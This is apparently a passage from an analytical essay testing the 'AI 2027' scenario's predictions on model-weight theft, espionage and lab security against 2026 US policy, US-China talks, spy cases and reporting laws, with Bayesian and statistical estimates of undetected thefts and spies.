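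The June order lists protecting American inventions from theft among its aims, but none of its instructions requires developers to secure their weights. It calls for security and insider-risk protections only for models that companies lend the government. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers can decline to join the programme but can't decline the label, which the NSA assigns using a test that outsiders can't see or contest.

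The framework for sharing models was due by 1 August, a month before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Because the test is classified, outsiders would not learn that Astra had received the label unless the government or OpenAI announced it. Although the framework was voluntary, weeks after the order the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios.

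On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI developers signed the White House accord on super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor could in principle check how well a company protects its model weights, though no one has publicly done so. Whether this happens depends on standards that did not yet exist. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to write them, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

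Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created to follow up the accord. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The group commissioned a report on AI's risks, including cyberattacks, biological dangers and control of the models. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents.

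Michael is to build the system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This measure is the closest to the scenario's concerns, because a company whose model weights were stolen would presumably report the theft there. Anthropic would also be reporting its worst failures to the official who calls it a supply chain risk, which gives it a reason to report as little as it can.

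The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating cases against those who misuse AI, including foreign states and the hackers they sponsor. The task force doesn't require AI companies to secure their systems.

Binding security rules for AI developers did exist outside Washington. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on with adequate cybersecurity. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires a RAND security level or a comparable standard, so a company could comply at SL2. *AI 2027* has the federal government impose stricter rules,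 late and through a contract, whereas in reality the EU and California acted first with weaker ones.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In AI 2027, the U.S. and Chinese governments deal with each other through theft, cyberattacks and troop movements around Taiwan. In reality, they had started talking about AI by September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel between them for reporting AI incidents.

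ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He told CNBC after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

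Such a channel would be most useful in a case like July's attack on Hugging Face, when the victim didn't know for days who was responsible. If American agents had accidentally broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could easily have taken it for an NSA operation, and a quick explanation might have prevented retaliation. The channel would help much less with a theft like the one in *AI 2027*, which is unmistakably a state operation that China does not want to explain. The published texts promise communication about incidents but do not forbid either side from spying on or sabotaging the other.

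In the scenario, open American sabotage begins after the theft of Agent-2, so it is not expected yet. Dean forecast only tiny effects from sabotage before then. The reports about the NSA and Mythos come closest to his forecast, but they name countries, not AI developers, whose networks the agency might enter, and they describe intrusion without any attempt to damage training runs or data. GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies, but Anthropic described that campaign as espionage too. None of these accounts is a credible report that either government has attacked the other's AI projects to slow them down.

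The US government's known response to the theft of AI secrets was also milder than the cyberattacks on DeepCent that the President orders in AI 2027. After a jury convicted Ding of stealing Google's secrets, the State Department publicly sanctioned his company and its alleged backers. But Ding was an engineer who wanted to start a business, and the US might respond much more strongly if the Chinese state stole a frontier model.

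## Predictions that cannot yet be checked

*AI 2027* sets its main espionage prediction, China's theft of a frontier model, in February 2027, so neither the theft nor the predicted response from Washington can be checked yet. Other predictions have passed their dates, but only intelligence agencies or the AI companies have the evidence. A few use measures that nobody applies, so checking them would take further work even with full access to a company's records.

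### What the scenario sets in 2027

Real progress has run at about 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 22 months after publication, so at the slower pace the theft would happen between September 2027 and early 2028. If no theft has happened by March 2027, the date will be wrong, but the reasoning behind it could still be right. The scenario gives China one good chance to steal a model, and China saves it for Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The fairer test is whether China steals the first real model that gives a company a similar boost.

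Several other predictions for 2027 depend on the theft. In the scenario, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, and OpenBrain raises its weight security to level 4 because one of its models has just been stolen. If no theft happens, the prediction about retaliation can't be tested, and a company still at level 3 in December 2027 would contradict Dean's table but not his account of what pushes companies to improve their security.

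Whether a theft would lead to strong security is also uncertain. The ten people in Dean's January 2025 poll gave a 33% chance that, if the US government learned China had stolen a model with a perfect Cybench score, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean allowed twelve months instead. His table has OpenBrain reaching level 5 protection of secrets in December 2027, but his text puts it in 2028.

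The retaliatory cyberattacks in AI 2027 may remain hidden even after their predicted date passes. In the scenario they do no serious immediate damage, and neither government would have much reason to announce a failed operation.

### Due, but secret

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence steps up its plans to steal model weights in mid-2026. Only Chinese records, a defector or an American agency with a good source could confirm this. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood argued that state-backed operatives were using "increasingly aggressive methods" against American AI. He discussed both methods already in use and methods that China "might employ in the future", but neither is evidence of a particular plan.

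Spies among AI companies' employees are nearly as hard to confirm. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI, with trying to record audio using a device behind a television in a company conference room, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. They charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing secrets or acting for a foreign state, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". The government had not said whether he was acting alone, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). He would not count toward Dean's forecast even if he were a Saudi agent, because it covers only people who leak to the other side in the US-China race.

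OpenAI and Anthropic take the threat of foreign spies seriously. OpenAI's employee training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how both companies were responding to the threat, including OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA. These precautions would make sense however many spies a company had found, even if it had found none.

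Dean also forecasts that American spies in China will include ten compromised employees at DeepCent in December 2025, falling to three a year later as the Chinese government tightens control. Outsiders know even less about these spies.

The companies' security levels are still mostly secret, but on 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta's (2026) summary of the same story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, makes the stronger claim that both companies are below level 3.

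The reported rating is a little lower than the 3.3 that Dean forecast for OpenBrain's weights and well above the 2.4 he forecast for its secrets. It doesn't distinguish weights from secrets, so it can't settle either forecast. But it suggests that someone has assessed the companies on RAND's scale and that the results exist.

Two other predictions for December 2026 depend on private information. One is that OpenBrain's best internal model will get a perfect score on Cybench, and the other is that sabotage will slow each side by one or two percent.

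### How far silence counts against a theft

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Bayes' rule can show how much this lack of evidence should lower the estimated chance that one has.

Suppose that before looking at the public record, someone thought there was a 10% chance that a state had stolen such weights by December 2026. Dean's poll gives a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a theft within a month. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the public then hears about it. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds:

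1. A theft happens in 100 worlds and does not happen in 900.
2. The government finds out in 47 of the 100 worlds with a theft.
3. The public hears about it in half of those, or 23.5.
4. That leaves 76.5 worlds with a theft that the public knows nothing about.
5. The public record is silent in 976.5 worlds altogether, and a theft has happened in 76.5 of them, or 7.8%.

Nearly two years without a reported theft therefore lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7.8%, assuming that nobody falsely reports one. The result depends much more on the starting estimate than on the lack of reports.

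| Chance of a theft before looking | Chance the government detects it | Chance the public then hears | Chance of a theft after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 47% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 47% | 50% | 24.7% |

The 30% in the last row is not extreme. A November 2024 forecast of a 75% chance of a theft before 2030, spread evenly over time, would imply about a 30% chance by December 2026. In Dean's other poll, 21 of 27 security professionals thought a theft before 2030 was more likely than not.

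The 47% comes from only ten people, but changing it by ten percentage points either way would leave the final answer between 7.4% and 8.3%.

A bigger problem is that the poll asked about a theft in 2027. The participants may have expected the government to be watching AI companies more closely by then, so a theft in 2025 or 2026 could be less likely to be detected within a month. But a theft in early 2025 would have had almost two years to come to light, not one month. These differences change the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which has the larger effect.

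The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against frequent thefts than against a single theft. If states had stolen weights ten times, and each theft had an independent 23.5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be about 7%. But the thefts would not be independent if a thief repeatedly used the same undetected way in.

The lack of reported thefts does little to favour *AI 2027* over other forecasts, because a forecast in which China never steals a model would also have no theft before 2027.

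### How long espionage has stayed hidden

Past cases give a rough check on the assumed chances of detection and publicity.

| Case | Spying or intrusion began | Victim or government noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall, a Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project | Late 1944 | About 1950 | Mid-1990s |
| Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought | 2014 | September 2018 | November 2018 |
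| SolarWinds, an American software maker | September 2019 | December 2020 | December 2020 |
| OpenAI's internal messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 |

Hall is the most extreme case. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet messages, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. Prosecuting him could have exposed the codebreaking, so the government kept quiet for more than forty years. Dean based his rate of compromised staff partly on known spies in the Manhattan Project. The same count made from public information in 1960 would have missed Hall and produced too low a rate.

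US officials blamed China for the Starwood intrusion and Russia's foreign intelligence service for SolarWinds. Marriott owned Starwood for two years before it noticed the intrusion into the reservation system. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers software containing the attackers' code. The security company FireEye discovered this in December while investigating a break-in on its own network. In both cases, the public learned of the intrusion within about three months of its discovery, so nearly all the delay came from the time taken to detect it.

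At OpenAI, the delay came from the company's decision not to disclose a breach publicly. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that a hacker read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the FBI or the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved. The public learned about the breach fifteen months later, from two anonymous sources.

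There is no evidence that a state was behind this attack. But if OpenAI's executives were wrong about who the hacker was, their decision would have kept a state's theft secret. The attack was just the sort of minor theft of secrets that *AI 2027* describes, and it came through the company's messaging platform, a route that Dean names in his supplement.

These cases don't show how long detection typically takes, because they are well known partly for having lasted so long, and the longest-running operations may still be secret. Stealing weights should be easier to notice than reading messages, since it means moving terabytes of data. In the scenario, OpenBrain detects the theft the same morning. But all three state cases went unnoticed for more than a year, so the poll's 47% within a month looks optimistic if the thief is careful.

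The assumed 50% chance of publicity is harder to check. American agencies sometimes accuse China publicly. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. But the agencies could make that accusation without exposing a secret source, because AI companies can see distillation in their own customers' requests. If an agency learned of a stolen model from a spy in Beijing, announcing the theft could endanger the spy.

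### How many spies to expect

Dean forecast that 1% of OpenBrain's privileged staff would be compromised in December 2026. If each of 200 people independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

The poll's 51% for a group of 200 chosen to keep spies out implies a much lower rate, about 0.36% per person.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told a podcast he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence beyond his having worked there. By the method used above, a company with 2,000 privileged staff would have a 90% chance of employing at least one spy if each of them had only about a 0.12% chance of being one.

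| Source of the rate | Rate per person | Chance of at least one in 200 | Expected number in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's 90%, applied to one company | 0.12% | 21% | 2 |
| Dean's poll, for a vetted group | 0.36% | 51% | 7 |
| Dean's forecast for 2024 | 0.5% | 63% | 10 |
| Dean's forecast for 2026 | 1% | 87% | 20 |

Coxon's claim implies about a tenth as many spies as Dean's forecast. At any of these rates, a company with 2,000 privileged staff would probably have at least one, so finding one spy would do little to show which rate is right.

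The assumption of independence matters a lot. An intelligence service with one person inside a company can use them to find others, while a company that attracts no interest may have no spies at all. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a spy rate of 2% or zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one spy in a group of 200 falls from 87% to 49%. The poll's 51% could therefore be consistent with Dean's 1%, and the poll implies 0.36% only if everyone carries the same risk.

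The participants were asked about any foreign spy or coerced person, not only China's, so the implied rate for Chinese spies would be lower than 0.36%.

### Tests that nobody runs

An auditor testing Dean's 95% standard for weight security directly would need to see a company stop at least 59 independent attacks in a row to be 95% confident that it met the standard. A company that stopped only 95% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 59 in a row.

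An attack in RAND's third class costs up to $1 million, so 59 of them would cost up to $59 million. The total would rise to as much as $590 million for the fourth class and $59 billion for the fifth. The company would also fix weaknesses after each attempt, so the auditor would not be testing the same system 59 times.

In practice, an assessor would check a company's controls against RAND's list and judge which level it meets. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic probably came from a similar process. Such judgements can be useful, but two good assessors could disagree about whether a company is at level 3, and neither could prove they were right.

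The test for secrets is hard to apply because someone would first have to rank everything the company had learned that month to find the ten most useful kilobytes. Researchers often don't know which result matters most until months later, and a rival with different methods might rank the results differently. The 2023 hacker read discussions of OpenAI's latest technology, but nobody can say whether those discussions included more than one kilobyte of that month's ten most useful.

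Dean also uses the measure inconsistently. He defines privileged employees as those with access to more than a tenth of the top 20 kilobytes, but elsewhere he counts about 2,000 people with access to more than a tenth of the top 10. For a simpler version, an auditor could ask senior researchers to list the month's most valuable results, then check access records to see who could open them. That would test the figure of 2,000 employees but not how well the company could stop a thief.

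Checking the sabotage figures would require knowing how fast each company would have progressed without sabotage. In Dean's one worked example, China's sabotage leaves OpenBrain with a multiplier of 25 instead of 27.78 in August 2027. That is a 10% slowdown, but his table lists 3% for OpenBrain that month and 10% for DeepCent. At 3%, the multiplier without sabotage would have been about 25.8. A company that found poisoned data could confirm that sabotage had happened, but it would struggle to tell whether it had lost 1% or 3% of its pace.

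### What reporting laws would release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy who quietly copied a model would probably not trigger a report. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names.

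New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, so it may have the same gap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Developers that sign its security chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, but the office does not have to publish the report.

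In the United States, Michael's planned early-warning system would also give information to the government before the public. The White House accord is voluntary and doesn't require its outside auditors to publish their findings.

| Prediction | What would settle it | Who has the evidence | Would these rules make it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals a frontier model's weights | Network records, or the model found on Chinese servers | The company, and American and Chinese intelligence | No, though the EU's AI Office might learn of it |
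| The US retaliates with cyberattacks | Declassified orders, or damage reported by the Chinese developer | Both governments and the developer | No |
| Companies reach SL4 or SL5 | An outside assessment with a published method | The companies and their assessors | Only if an auditor chose to publish |
| China planned a theft in 2026 | Internal records or a defector's account | Chinese intelligence, perhaps American agencies | No |
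| Twenty compromised staff at one company | Counter-intelligence files; prosecutions would give a minimum | The FBI and Chinese intelligence | No, but court cases would reveal some |
| An internal model scores 100% on Cybench | A test under Dean's conditions | The developer | No |
| Sabotage slows each side by 1 or 2% | Evidence of sabotage, plus an estimate of lost research time | The attacker, and the victim if it noticed | No |

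The Cybench prediction would be the easiest to settle without a new law. A developer could keep a copy of its best model from December 2026 and run the puzzles later under Dean's conditions. The developer would have to check whether the model had seen the solutions in training, because competitors often publish them after a contest and a perfect score from memory would not show that the model could hack.
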